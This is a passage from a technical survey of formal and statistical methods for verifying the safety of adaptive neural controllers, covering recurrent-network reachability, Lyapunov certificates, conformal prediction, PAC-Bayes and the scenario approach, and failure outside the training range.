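A finite analysis can sometimes establish safety for all time. In one of Chaudhury and colleagues' tests, the set computed for step 23 lay inside the set for step 22, so the vehicle can never leave the step 22 set. For a policy with memory, the same containment has to hold for the joint set of positions and hidden states (or history windows), for every value of the context.

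### The size of the joint state

Rapid Motor Adaptation records 30 measurements and 12 actions per step, so its 50-step window contains 2,100 numbers. The current measurements add 30, the true context adds 17, and the estimate ẑ adds eight because the controller holds it between updates. The joint state therefore has at least 2,155 dimensions. Halving each dimension once would produce at least 2^2155 boxes, a number with about 650 digits.

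Almost none of these boxes contains a history that could occur. If the simulator has no random disturbances and the initial contents of the window are fixed, the starting state and the context determine the entire history. The verifier could then split only the 47 or more dimensions of the starting state and context, and bound the whole run as a function of them. But the calculation would have to pass through at least 50 copies of the plant and the policy before the window contained only new data. Random disturbances would add dimensions at every step.

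Chaudhury and colleagues describe this choice between bounding one step repeatedly and bounding many steps at once. Bounding many steps at once takes more computation, but it preserves more of the links between steps, which repeated one-step bounding discards when the final box cannot represent them. Neither approach has come close to handling a system of this size. The published analyses that avoid sampling cover recurrent controllers with about a dozen memory units.

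### Exact sets for small recurrent networks

A recurrent network replaces the window with a hidden state of fixed size, but no general algorithm can verify it over unlimited time. Lecture notes by Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, cover the emptiness problem, the undecidable problem of deciding whether any input sequence, of whatever length, leads a given recurrent network to accept. A verifier can still check a limited number of steps or look for an invariant set, though the search may fail even if the controller is safe.

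Early methods unrolled the network into an ordinary one that gained a layer with each time step. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoided this growth by searching for invariants of the hidden state. The resulting problem is smaller, but the approximation can be too loose to give an answer.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute the reachable sets exactly for networks with ReLU units. They represent each set as a hybrid zonotope, which has the form

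{ c + Gξ + Hβ : each ξᵢ is between −1 and 1, each βⱼ is −1 or 1, and Aξ + Bβ = d }.

Each choice of the binary variables β gives one convex piece, so the whole set can be a union of many pieces. This suits ReLU units, which are linear on either side of zero. A unit whose input could have either sign adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations.

The method computes the set of pairs (x(1), x(t)) of states from the same run. Shared equations keep the two states linked through every layer and time step. If the starting state included the context as a constant, shared equations could also keep the context linked to its history. Zhang and Xu do not include a context, however. A ReLU network could also only approximate a product such as b u, because the product is not piecewise linear.

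Their main example is a pair of carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables. One recurrent network with four memory units approximates the carts, and another with eight approximates a model predictive controller. Zhang and Xu computed the exact sets up to the fifth time point, 0.4 seconds after the start. By then, nine ReLU units could have inputs of either sign, up from three at the second time point, so the set had up to 512 pieces. To limit this growth, the user can cap the number of binary variables. The method then keeps the units with the largest approximation error exact and replaces the others with a convex approximation. The resulting sets are larger but still safe to use.

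Zhang and Xu also compute backward sets, which contain all the starting states that lead to a given unsafe region. A verifier can use them to construct actual failures instead of only reporting that a proof did not succeed. But the sets are exact only for the two networks. To apply the result to the carts, a verifier would also need a bound on how much the carts differ from the network that approximates them. Zhang and Xu give neither this bound nor any run times.

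### Replacing the memory with a bounded error

Another way to keep the problem small is to leave out the memory and let the estimate be wrong by any amount up to a limit. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do this for controllers that estimate the plant's state from a camera or other sensors. The controller receives x + e instead of x, where e can change at every instant within fixed bounds. Let l(x) be the signed distance from x to the nearest failure state. The analysis computes

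V(x, t) = the minimum of l(x(τ)) over all errors, all disturbances and all times τ from t to T.

If V is positive, no permitted sequence of errors can cause a failure before time T. The program calculates V backwards from T on a grid of states.

In the first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and has to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. The model has three state variables, and the calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. It showed that the aircraft is safe from its starting position, provided that the errors in the camera-based estimates stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of the errors in a test set. At that rate, if the camera supplied ten independent estimates per second, about 47% of runs would contain at least one error outside the bounds. The proof would not cover those runs, although such an error need not cause a failure.

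The second case study is a rover that navigates in the dark with a neural network. The error bound grows with the time since the rover last switched on its headlights. Bounding the network's output over 100 million grid points took about 30 minutes, and calculating V for a five-second horizon took another 20 seconds. For the model predictive controller that the network imitates, Lin and colleagues also tried 10,000 random error sequences from each starting state. These tests missed many unsafe states that the analysis found.

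Because the method stores V on a grid, it does not have to fit a box around the reachable set at every step. In a comparison on a simplified rover problem, the region that NNV 2.0, an established set-propagation tool, marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds, as NNV's approximation errors accumulated from step to step. However, a grid has its own numerical error. At 100 points per dimension, adding one context variable to the rover would also require ten billion points.

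To apply this method to an inferred context, a verifier would add the true context as a constant and give the policy the context plus an error. The error bound could depend on the time since the context last changed, as the rover's depends on the time since its lights were on. But the bound still needs a separate proof, and the analysis allows every error within it regardless of the history. On the small plant, an estimate that can be anywhere from 0.2 to 4 leads to the same false alarm as before.

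### Lyapunov proofs with an observer

For proofs without a time limit, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, include the estimator in the Lyapunov function. Their controller does not measure the whole state x, only an output y = h(x). An observer, which estimates the state from past measurements, updates its estimate by

x̂(t+1) = f(x̂(t), u(t)) + φ(x̂(t), y(t) − h(x̂(t))) − φ(x̂(t), 0),

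where f is the plant model and φ is a neural network. The two φ terms cancel when the predicted output is correct, so a correct estimate stays correct. The joint state consists of x and the error e = x̂ − x, and the proof requires a function V(x, e) to fall by a fixed fraction at each step throughout the certified region. The observer's memory is thus part of the proof, at the cost of twice as many dimensions.

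One of Yang and colleagues' examples is a pendulum whose controller measures only the angle. Its motor can supply only a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. They certified a region of attraction in the four dimensions of state and error, and also certified one for a planar quadrotor. They describe these as the first formally verified neural controllers and observers for general nonlinear plants.

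The quadrotor proof took 8.9 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for a controller that measures the full state. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduced these times to 0.8 hours and 49 seconds. Its method trains the networks on the verifier's bounds over whole boxes of states, splitting the difficult boxes during training and reusing them in the final proof. The certified region for the quadrotor with an observer also became 164 times larger. Verification with the observer still took about 60 times as long as without it.

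These proofs come closer than the others to a robust certificate for a controller with memory, but they assume a known plant. Only the initial conditions are uncertain, and the observer uses f. Treating an unknown b as an extra, constant state variable would make the Lyapunov condition fail. If x and u are zero and b̂ is wrong, the plant stays at rest, so the error cannot be detected from the data and V cannot decrease. The proof should therefore require x to converge but not b̂, just as Neural-Fly's theorem does not require its coefficients to converge.

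A history window has a different problem near the target. When the plant is at rest, the window fills with zeros, so the encoder produces the same estimate in every context. If the encoder is continuous, and the policy is smooth and outputs zero at x = 0 for any estimate, the controller behaves almost like a single fixed gain for small movements. No fixed gain stabilizes the small plant for every b from 0.2 to 4, so for some b a small deviation will grow until the encoder can distinguish the context. It is therefore impossible to prove with a Lyapunov function that such a policy converges to zero in every context. At best, one can prove that the state stays in a small region around the target. The fixed controller with memory from the first section avoids this problem because its past inputs affect its action even when x = 0.

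### Estimating the share of unsafe hidden states

If a proof is out of reach, a verifier can try to measure how often the memory leads to a bad action. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) proposes the method RNN-ProVe. For a given situation, such as a robot standing next to an obstacle, it estimates what share of the feasible hidden states (those that some real history could produce) would make the policy choose the wrong action.

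Calculating the volume of the violating hidden states exactly is provably #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting how many combinations of true and false satisfy a logical formula. The proof considers a single time step with a fixed observation, so the hidden state is the only input and the recurrent network acts as an ordinary network. Earlier work had shown how to build an ordinary network whose output is positive exactly for the combinations that satisfy a given formula, and measuring the volume of those inputs amounts to counting the combinations. The problem is therefore hard even without a long history. But this is a worst-case result over all networks, so it does not rule out calculating the volume exactly for a small network, or proving that a particular policy has no violations.

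RNN-ProVe approximates the answer in three steps. During reinforcement learning, it records which hidden states occur in which situations. It then trains a classifier to recognize feasible combinations of state and situation. Finally, it draws hidden states at random, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how many lead to the wrong action.

The error bound is the sum of the classifier's error rate on held-out data, the uncertainty in that rate, and the sampling error of the final count. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent samples are enough to keep a sampling error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the classifier is wrong 1% of the time and the other two terms may each contribute 2 percentage points. Bounding the total error by 5 points with 99.9% confidence then takes about 10,400 samples to test the classifier and as many again for the count.

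Marzari and Marchesini tested the method on agents that cross a grid while seeing only the neighbouring cells. The table gives the average share of hidden states that led to a collision.

| Grid | Memory units | All random hidden states | Accepted hidden states | Exhaustive method | Time for exhaustive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 3.6 minutes |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.2% | 13.4% | 13.0% | 17.5 minutes |
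| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.9% | 0.8% | No result | Over 45 minutes |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds for a million samples, excluding classifier training. Without the classifier, the violation rate on the smallest grid would have appeared 17 times too high, because most random hidden states cannot occur. Pairing b̂ = 0.2 with b = 4 on the small plant produces the same kind of false alarm. The method also found violation rates of 1.2% and 1.7% on two tasks in which a pair of agents push a box together, with 16 and 32 memory units respectively.

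The stated error bounds are too optimistic for the largest grid. The theorem measures error relative to all hidden states, but the violation percentages are shares of the accepted states, which made up only 12.7% of the sample. The classifier's error rate on this grid was 1.64%. If it had wrongly rejected 1.64% of all hidden states, and all of those led to collisions, the true violation rate would be about 12%, not 0.8%. The published bound allows an error of only 2.6 percentage points. On the two smaller grids, the classifier was almost perfect, so the mismatch makes little difference, and the exhaustive method, which used the same classifier, gave similar results.

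The percentages also give every accepted hidden state the same weight, but a deployed robot may encounter some of these states constantly and others almost never, so the percentages are not failure rates in operation. RNN-ProVe handles only discrete states, observations and actions. Marzari and Marchesini leave continuous ones to future work, and a walking robot would require them.

The most serious limitation for a context-conditioned policy is that the classifier learns feasibility from training histories. If a robot trained with loads up to 6 kg has to carry 8 kg, its stumbles may produce hidden states that never occurred in training. The classifier may reject these states as infeasible, which would remove the cases that lead to a fall from the analysis. Testing the classifier on held-out data would not expose the problem, because those data also come from training. The same problem can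 occur inside the training range for rare contexts, such as a weak motor combined with a heavy load. A verifier could give the classifier the true context as an additional input and report the violation rate for each context, which would at least show where there are too few training histories to support an estimate.

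## Statistical guarantees from sampled contexts

When a policy is too large for any proof, a verifier can run the whole system in independently drawn contexts and count the failures. This gives a bound on the failure rate that does not depend on the size of the network or the length of its memory, so it applies even to a controller like Rapid Motor Adaptation. The bound is weaker than a robust certificate, which rules out failure for every plant in the set.

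### Counting failures

If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%, and it is lower for any larger p. A verifier who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.1%. In general, n runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. The claim of 90% success from the second section needs only 29 such runs.

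A test with failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a higher one. One failure in 3,000 runs gives a bound of 0.16%, and five give 0.35%. These are Clopper-Pearson bounds, which Lindemann and colleagues list among the tools for pass-or-fail data. The controller u = −0.5x fails in 7.6% of contexts on the small plant, so it would complete 29 runs without a failure only about one time in ten. A test of 1,000 runs would typically contain 76 failures, which gives an upper bound of 9.1% and confirms the claim that the controller succeeds in at least 90% of contexts. Hoeffding's inequality, which RNN-ProVe uses to count unsafe hidden states, is simpler but gives a much looser bound when failures are rare. For 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 2.2%.

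The contexts must be drawn independently. Suppose a laboratory owns 30 machines, each with its own constant b, and runs each one 100 times without a failure. The 3,000 runs cover only 30 contexts, so the upper bound on the share of faulty machines is 9.5%, and more runs on the same machines would not lower it.

### What a clean test leaves open

The bound does not limit the failure rate in any particular context. If payload, friction and motor strength are independent and uniformly distributed, all three fall in the worst 5% of their ranges once in 8,000 draws on average. A test of 3,000 runs has only a 31% chance of including such a case, and the policy could fail in every such case without exceeding the 0.1% bound.

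A verifier who knows which region of operating conditions to worry about can sample it separately, and 3,000 runs without a failure give the same 0.1% bound within that region. To claim a failure rate below 0.1% in each of 20 regions, with 95% confidence in all 20 claims together, the verifier needs about 6,000 such runs per region, or 120,000 in total. That is feasible in a fast simulator but not on hardware. Someone must also identify the regions beforehand.

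Reusing the test contexts weakens the result, and the final report may not reveal the reuse. Suppose an engineer tests 100 versions of a policy on the same 3,000 contexts and deploys one that passed. If every version has a true failure rate of 0.1%, about five will pass by luck. If all 100 versions were fixed before the test, a valid bound on the failure rate of whichever one the engineer picks is 0.25%. This correction is not enough if the engineer retrained the policy to avoid the failures found in the test, because the new version may have learned the test contexts themselves. The simplest remedy is to draw new contexts for the final version and use them once.

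The count also applies only to the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a motor delay that makes the real robot fall, the robot could fail on every real run even after 3,000 simulated runs without a failure.

### When deployment differs from the test

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Failure is an event, so if the test and deployment distributions are ε apart, the failure probability can rise by at most ε. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) use the same rule in the form g(β) = max(0, β − ε), where a statement that holds with probability β under test conditions holds with probability at least g(β) after the shift.

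Even a small shift in the distribution can greatly weaken the guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues simulate an F-16 whose starting altitude averages 1,000 feet, with a standard deviation of 10, and whose speed averages 650 feet per second, with a standard deviation of 5. For deployment they change the averages to 998 and 651. From data, they estimate ε, the distance between the two distributions, as 0.129, which raises a failure bound of 0.1% to 13%. The exact distance is about 0.11, which still gives a bound of more than 11%.

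This is a worst case, in which all the extra probability lands on contexts where the controller fails, but it can occur. Suppose the small plant's real growth factor is 1.21 instead of 1.2. Under u = −0.5x, this has the same effect as lowering every b by 0.02, which shifts the uniform distribution by ε = 0.02/3.8, or 0.5%. The failure rate rises from 7.6% to 8.2%, the full amount the bound allows, because the shift adds contexts at the weak end, where this controller fails.

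Total variation gives a loose bound for other shifts. If b is uniform from 0.2 to 4 in the test but from 0.2 to 2.1 in deployment, the total variation distance ε is 0.5, and a bound of 0.1% becomes 50.1%. The ratio rule from the second section gives 0.2%, because no context is more than twice as frequent in deployment as in the test. The ratio rule does not apply if deployment includes any context that the test could not produce. If 1% of deployment contexts are new in this way and the rest follow the test distribution, ε is 0.01 and the failure probability is at most 1.1%.

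If all deployment contexts lie outside the tested set, ε is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The same is true of a robot that always carries exactly 4 kg, even if the test drew loads uniformly from 0 to 6 kg, because the test distribution gives that exact load a probability of zero while deployment gives it a probability of one. The statistical bound therefore applies to a fleet whose loads vary like those in the test, but not to one robot with a known load.

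Lindemann and colleagues suggest either estimating ε from deployment data or choosing it as a safety margin. They define the shift on whole trajectories, so by the data processing inequality, anything computed from a trajectory shifts by no more than ε. This makes the assumption general but demanding, because the distance also counts harmless differences. If every real trajectory contains a tiny vibration that no simulated one has, ε is 1 even if the vibration is harmless.

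### Conformal prediction for trajectories

Counting reduces each run to success or failure. Conformal prediction keeps a number for each run, such as the largest distance from the target, and bounds that number for the next run. The number is called a nonconformity score. The verifier collects scores from K calibration runs, sorts them, and takes the pth smallest as the bound C, where

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

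and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding C. If the new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. It therefore stays at or below C with probability at least 1 − δ. The method needs no model of the plant or the policy, but K must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. This is 19 runs for δ = 5% and 999 for δ = 0.1%. With fewer runs, the bound is infinite.

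If the score is the largest prediction error at any time in a run, the bound defines a tube around the predicted path that contains the entire run with probability 1 − δ. Calibrating each time step separately requires more runs. Splitting a total δ of 5% equally across 50 steps leaves 0.1% for each, which raises the minimum from 19 calibration runs to 999.

On the small plant, suppose the score is |x| after 50 steps from x(0) = 1 under u = −0.5x. With b uniform from 0.2 to 4 and many calibration runs, the 95% bound is about 1.3, the 99% bound is about 49, and the worst context gives 117. The 95% bound can therefore be moderate even when errors in the remaining 5% of contexts are very large.

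Lindemann and colleagues tested a trajectory method on the F-16 simulator, which has 16 state variables. The aircraft had to stay above 100 feet and fly no faster than 650 feet per second whenever it was below 300 feet. A recurrent network predicted the rest of each flight from its first part. The score was the difference between the predicted and actual margins by which the flight met the requirement. With 700 calibration flights and a target of 95%, the bound held in 93.4% of 500 repetitions, which is within chance variation.

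The guarantee holds on average over both the calibration runs and the new run, so 999 runs are enough for δ = 0.1%, while counting requires about 3,000 for the same δ. For 37% of calibration sets of 999 runs, the true probability that a new run exceeds the largest score is above 0.1%. An engineer who calibrates once and then operates the machine for years needs the stronger, calibration-conditional guarantee, which holds with a chosen confidence for the calibration set actually drawn but requires a higher quantile or more runs.

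Robust conformal prediction accounts for a shift by taking a quantile near 1 − δ + ε instead of 1 − δ, where ε bounds the total variation distance. In the F-16 example with ε = 0.129, Lindemann and colleagues set δ to 20%. By their formula, C becomes the 652nd smallest of 700 scores, whereas the ordinary method uses the 561st. In the tests, the ordinary bound fell short of 80% coverage after the shift and the robust bound exceeded it. For δ = 5%, the same ε would require a quantile above 100%, so the robust bound would be infinite.

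If the ratio of each context's frequency in deployment to its frequency in calibration is known, a weighted conformal method can use these ratios to be less conservative. This suits a simulator, which records the true context of every run, but the method also needs the context frequencies in deployment. Conformal methods can also update their bounds during operation, as discussed in a later section.

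### PAC-Bayes bounds and the scenario approach

The methods described so far need runs that were not used to design the policy, but PAC-Bayes theory and the scenario approach can base a guarantee on the design data.

PAC-Bayes theory considers a policy drawn at random from a distribution over policies. The engineer fixes a prior distribution P before seeing any training environments, trains on N independent environments, and ends with a distribution Q. The bound depends on how far Q has moved from P, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P). In a standard form for the case without training failures, the average failure probability in new environments is at most

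[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/β)] / N,

with confidence 1 − β. For N = 3,000, β = 5% and a divergence of 100, this gives about 3.6%. The theorem holds for all Q at once, so training can minimize the bound itself, which Lindemann and colleagues point out as an important feature. It requires new environments to follow the training distribution, and it covers the average over policies drawn from Q rather than any one of them. If fresh simulated contexts cost almost nothing, a separate test is simpler and gives a tighter bound. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when environments are scarce, for example when each is a scan of a real building.

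The scenario approach samples N contexts and solves a design problem that must satisfy its constraints in all of them. If the problem is convex and has d design variables, the probability v that a new context violates the constraints obeys

P(v > s) ≤ Σ C(N, i) sⁱ (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, with i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N contexts.

For the small plant with b uniform from 0.2 to 2, one could choose the fixed gain k that minimizes the largest multiplier γ over the sampled contexts. The solution depends only on the smallest and largest sampled b, and a new context's multiplier exceeds γ exactly when its b falls outside that range. With 3,000 samples and two design variables, k and γ, the chance of this is at most 0.16% with 95% confidence. With ten design variables, the bound would be 0.52%. For a network with more weights than samples, this formula gives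 no bound. Lindemann and colleagues note that researchers have extended the approach to nonconvex problems and found close links to conformal prediction.

The table compares the methods for 3,000 sampled contexts without a failure.

| Method | What it bounds | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test runs | Failure probability of one fixed policy | 0.10%, with 95% confidence |
| Conformal prediction | Chance that the next run scores worse than all 3,000 | 0.03%, averaged over calibration sets |
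| PAC-Bayes, divergence of 100 | Average failure probability of a randomly drawn policy | 3.6%, with 95% confidence |
| Scenario approach, two design variables | Chance that a new context violates the level reached on the sample | 0.16%, with 95% confidence |

None of these bounds covers a context chosen in advance, and all assume that new contexts follow the sampled distribution.

### Stability certificates from samples

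A Lyapunov function has to decrease everywhere in a region, so checking 99.9% of the states is not enough. A trajectory may pass through the remaining 0.1%. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) therefore estimates the maximum of dV/dt in the region instead of the share of states that violate this condition. If the maximum is negative, the region lies within the region of attraction, provided that a separate proof covers a small neighbourhood of the target.

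Their method starts many random searches that climb towards large values of dV/dt. It divides the results into blocks and keeps the largest value in each. Extreme value theory describes how such block maxima are distributed. If the distribution has a negative shape parameter ξ, it has a finite upper end, which the method estimates as

z* = μ − σ/ξ,

where μ and σ are the fitted location and scale. The method then resamples the block maxima to get an upper confidence bound on z*, and accepts the region if this bound is negative.

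On a two-variable oscillator whose true region of attraction is known, sum-of-squares programming certified 95% of the region. The statistical method certified 83% with the same Lyapunov function and 37% with a simpler one. Zanotta and colleagues also applied their method to a linear system with 500 state variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. The exact methods they compared could handle at most 20 variables within the same ten-minute limit. However, the stability of a linear system this size is easy to establish from its eigenvalues, so the test shows that the computation scales but leaves open whether it works on hard cases.

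The confidence level holds only if the searches explored the region well enough, which finitely many searches cannot establish. They could all miss a narrow peak, just as a test of sampled contexts could miss a rare corner case. Zanotta and colleagues state that if the samples are within total variation distance δ of the ideal distribution, every probability guarantee weakens by at most δ. With δ = 0.05, 99.99% becomes 94.99% in the worst case.

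The estimate is also more sensitive to fitting errors in high dimensions. According to their theorem, an ordinary quadratic peak in N dimensions has ξ = −2/N. For N = 500 this is −0.004, which puts the upper end 250σ above μ. If the fit returned −0.008, the estimated upper end would be only 125σ above μ, and the method might accept a region that it should reject. A verifier could include the context as extra coordinates, but each one would make the extrapolation more sensitive to such errors.

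Another approach is to learn the Lyapunov function from sampled trajectories and bound the probability that it fails to decrease along a new one. For a class of functions with k effective degrees of freedom and n trajectories, this probability shrinks roughly as k/n. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, note that getting the failure probability below 1% for a high-dimensional system takes tens of thousands of trajectories. Since only a simulator can realistically supply that many, they ask how many more are needed to make the certificate hold for imperfect models too.

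An adversary may change dx/dt by up to ε‖x‖, and the stability certificate V must decrease along every resulting trajectory. The main assumption is a strong form of stability in which any two trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate ρ and an outside input affects their distance by a factor of at most γ. If γε < ρ, training against the adversary needs as many trajectories as ordinary training, up to constant factors. The limit on ε is necessary because, for dx/dt = −ρx, an adversary that adds εx makes the state diverge when ε exceeds ρ.

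Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary and a robust certificate on 1,000 trajectories of a damped pendulum, then increased the pendulum's mass and length by 10%. At the decay rate used in training, the ordinary certificate failed on every trajectory and the robust one succeeded on all of them. Mass and length are contexts in this report's sense, so the robust certificate acted as a common Lyapunov function for both versions of the pendulum on the sampled trajectories.

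The k/n bound matters mainly when training has used all the trajectories. With 3,000 fresh trajectories, a verifier can test a finished certificate by counting violations. If there are none, the violation probability is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, regardless of k. A learned V is still useful as a candidate certificate for a formal proof.

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) combines sampling with exhaustive verification. The method compresses the environment into a small discrete model, trains a simplified policy to imitate the original, and checks the simplified policy on every state of the model. It then uses samples to bound the mismatch between the model and the environment. The guarantee covers only the simplified policy, so the engineer has to deploy that policy instead of the original. Small mismatches also add up, so with a discount factor of 0.99,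 an average error of 0.01 in the model's transitions allows an average error of up to 0.99 in a discounted failure probability.

### Domain randomization as a latent Markov decision process

Statistical learning theory can also explain when training on random contexts should work. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models this training as a latent Markov decision process, which is a contextual Markov decision process with a probability distribution over contexts. The paper evaluates a trained policy by its sim-to-real gap, which is the best policy's return on the real system minus the trained policy's return on that system. It studies an ideal policy, the one with the highest average return over the simulated contexts among all policies that may use their full history.

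In Biedenkapp's toy example from the first section, the hidden context decides which of two actions earns the reward, so a policy benefits from remembering what happened in earlier steps. A policy without memory earns on average half the possible reward, and its gap to the maximum grows in proportion to the number of steps H. A policy that observes and remembers its reward can try one action and switch if it earns nothing, so it misses the reward on at most one step.

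For M candidate simulators, Chen and colleagues prove that the ideal policy's gap is at most of order

D √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore goes to zero as H grows. If every two simulators differ clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows only with a power of log H. Without that condition, no policy can avoid a gap of order √(DMH) in the worst case.

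The dependence on M comes from averaging. Suppose some policy first identifies the context and then acts well, with a gap of at most C in every simulator. The ideal policy has the highest average return, so its average gap over the M simulators is also at most C. But its gap in one simulator could be as large as MC if its gap in the others is zero. For continuous contexts, C is divided by the probability of drawing a context close to the real one, so the guarantee is weakest where training samples are rarest.

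The bounds are also loose. With 100 candidates, M³ is a million, so even without the other factors, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until an episode lasts more than a million steps. Rapid Motor Adaptation takes 100 actions per second, so a million steps would last nearly three hours.

The assumption about D is the most restrictive one for safety. A robot that cannot get up after a fall cannot return to its earlier states, so the theory excludes the failures that a verifier worries about most. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to H. The theory also assumes that the real system is one of the simulated ones and that training finds the ideal policy. It therefore supports using memory and randomization, but does not give a failure probability for any trained network.

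### Fitting the randomization to real data

If a wide range of contexts weakens the guarantee, engineers can use data from the real machine to narrow the training distribution. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) analyse this approach in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*. They fit a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters by choosing the mean and covariance that make a recorded set of real transitions most likely. The policy then trains on contexts drawn from this distribution.

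The convergence theorems show that as the data grow, the distribution's mean converges to the true parameters and its covariance to zero. This requires, among other things, that the real system is in the simulator's family and that the data identify its parameters. With enough data, more than half of the distribution lies within any chosen distance of the true parameters. By the averaging argument above, the factor M in the bound would then fall to at most 2. The theorems do not state how many transitions this takes.

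Data from a well-behaved controller may not identify the parameters. Under u = −x, for example, a growth factor of 1.2 with b = 1 fits data from the small plant as well as a growth factor of 4.2 with b = 4, as shown earlier. For such cases, Fickinger and colleagues prove only that the fit approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well. A policy trained on the wrong member of that set may be unstable on the real plant. If the real system is outside the simulator's family, the fit still converges to whatever explains the data best, but this does not ensure that the policy will work.

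The theorems assume one real system with one set of parameters, so fitting the training distribution to that system's data shrinks it towards a single context. Even a perfect fit can therefore be a problem for a controller that has to adapt. If a robot's data all came from walks with a 2 kg load, it would end up training almost entirely on 2 kg loads, and its encoder would get little training in recognising a 5 kg load. The engineer therefore has to keep the distribution as wide as the range of contexts expected in deployment, even if a narrower one fits the data from one machine better.

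## How guarantees fail outside the training range

A context-conditioned policy can fail in several ways outside its training range. Each failure violates a different assumption behind the guarantees, and most leave evidence in the data. The small plant x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t) illustrates them. The controller is again u = −(1.2/b̂) x with a one-step estimate b̂, but its encoder now restricts b̂ to the training range, [0.2, 4].

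### Contexts beyond the encoder's limits

If b = 5, the encoder outputs 4. Each step then multiplies the state by 1.2 (1 − 5/4) = −0.3, so the state still settles. As before, the loop is stable for any b/b̂ between 0.167 and 1.833. It is therefore stable up to b = 7.33 with b̂ stuck at 4, and down to b = 0.033 with b̂ stuck at 0.2. At b = 8 the multiplier is −1.2 and the state diverges. The state also diverges for every negative b, which reverses the actuator's effect. The encoder then outputs 0.2, the nearest value in its range, so the controller applies its highest gain in the wrong direction.

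The table gives the factor by which the size of x changes per step.

| b | Adaptive, b̂ limited to 0.2 to 4 | Fixed gain, u = −0.5x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.20 (grows) | 1.70 (grows) |
| 0.02 | 1.08 (grows) | 1.19 (grows) |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.15 (grows) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 4.2 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.80 (grows) |
| 8 | 1.20 (grows) | 2.80 (grows) |

The certificate for the fixed gain covers only b from 0.4 to 4.4, so robust certificates also have a limited range. Here the adaptive controller has the wider margin at both ends, but it fails much faster when b is negative.

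The wider margin comes from the limit on b̂. Above b = 4, the adaptive controller is the same as the fixed controller u = −0.3x, which a verifier can certify for b from 0.67 to 7.33. This holds only if the encoder's estimate stays at its limit. A trained network may extrapolate in any direction at b = 5, because no training history came from that value. Any estimate between 2.73 and 30 would keep the plant with b = 5 stable, but an estimate of 2.5 would make the state grow by 20% per step.

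Some encoders have a bounded output by design. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) splits the encoder's eight outputs into two groups of four and constrains the values in each group to be nonnegative and sum to one. A verifier can then bound the policy's action over every code the encoder could produce, but this bound doesn't show that the encoder will give an unfamiliar plant a suitable code.

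An encoder at its limit is easy to recognize on the small plant because its estimate stays at 0.2 or 4 and the next state repeatedly differs from the predicted one by (b − b̂)u. If the encoder extrapolates instead, the prediction error is the only sign, and a controller without a predictive model will not detect it.

### Different causes with the same history

An encoder works only if histories that look the same require the same action. Training can make this appear true when it is not. If the simulator varies only b, every sluggish response in the training data comes from a weak actuator.

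Suppose x = 0.1 and the controller, with b̂ = 1, applies u = −0.12. The next state is 0.09, so the encoder infers a weak actuator, with b̂ = 0.25. But a plant with b = 1 and a constant push of 0.09 would have produced the same history. The weak-actuator plant needs u = −0.432 to reach zero, while the pushed plant needs u = −0.198. The controller applies −0.432, which sends the pushed plant to −0.234, more than twice as far from the target as before. An input of −0.198 would have been acceptable for both plants, since it would have moved the weak-actuator plant from 0.09 to about 0.06. A robust controller that had to allow for a push would choose an input close to −0.198.

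Nothing in the history before the action indicates the error, which becomes visible only when the state lands at −0.234 instead of the predicted zero.

Confusing two causes is harmless if they need the same action. Suppose b = 1 but the plant's growth factor is 1.5 instead of 1.2. The estimates of b then converge to the wrong value, 0.8, but the resulting gain of 1.5 is right for this plant and sends the state to zero. The estimate in Rapid Motor Adaptation need not be correct in this same sense. A verifier therefore has to determine which unmodelled changes the encoder will map to a familiar context, and whether the response to that context suits them.

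### Contexts that change faster than the encoder can follow

A one-step estimate always describes the previous step. This is a mild weakness on the small plant, because the loop tolerates increases in b of up to 83% per step, or a fall to a sixth of its value.

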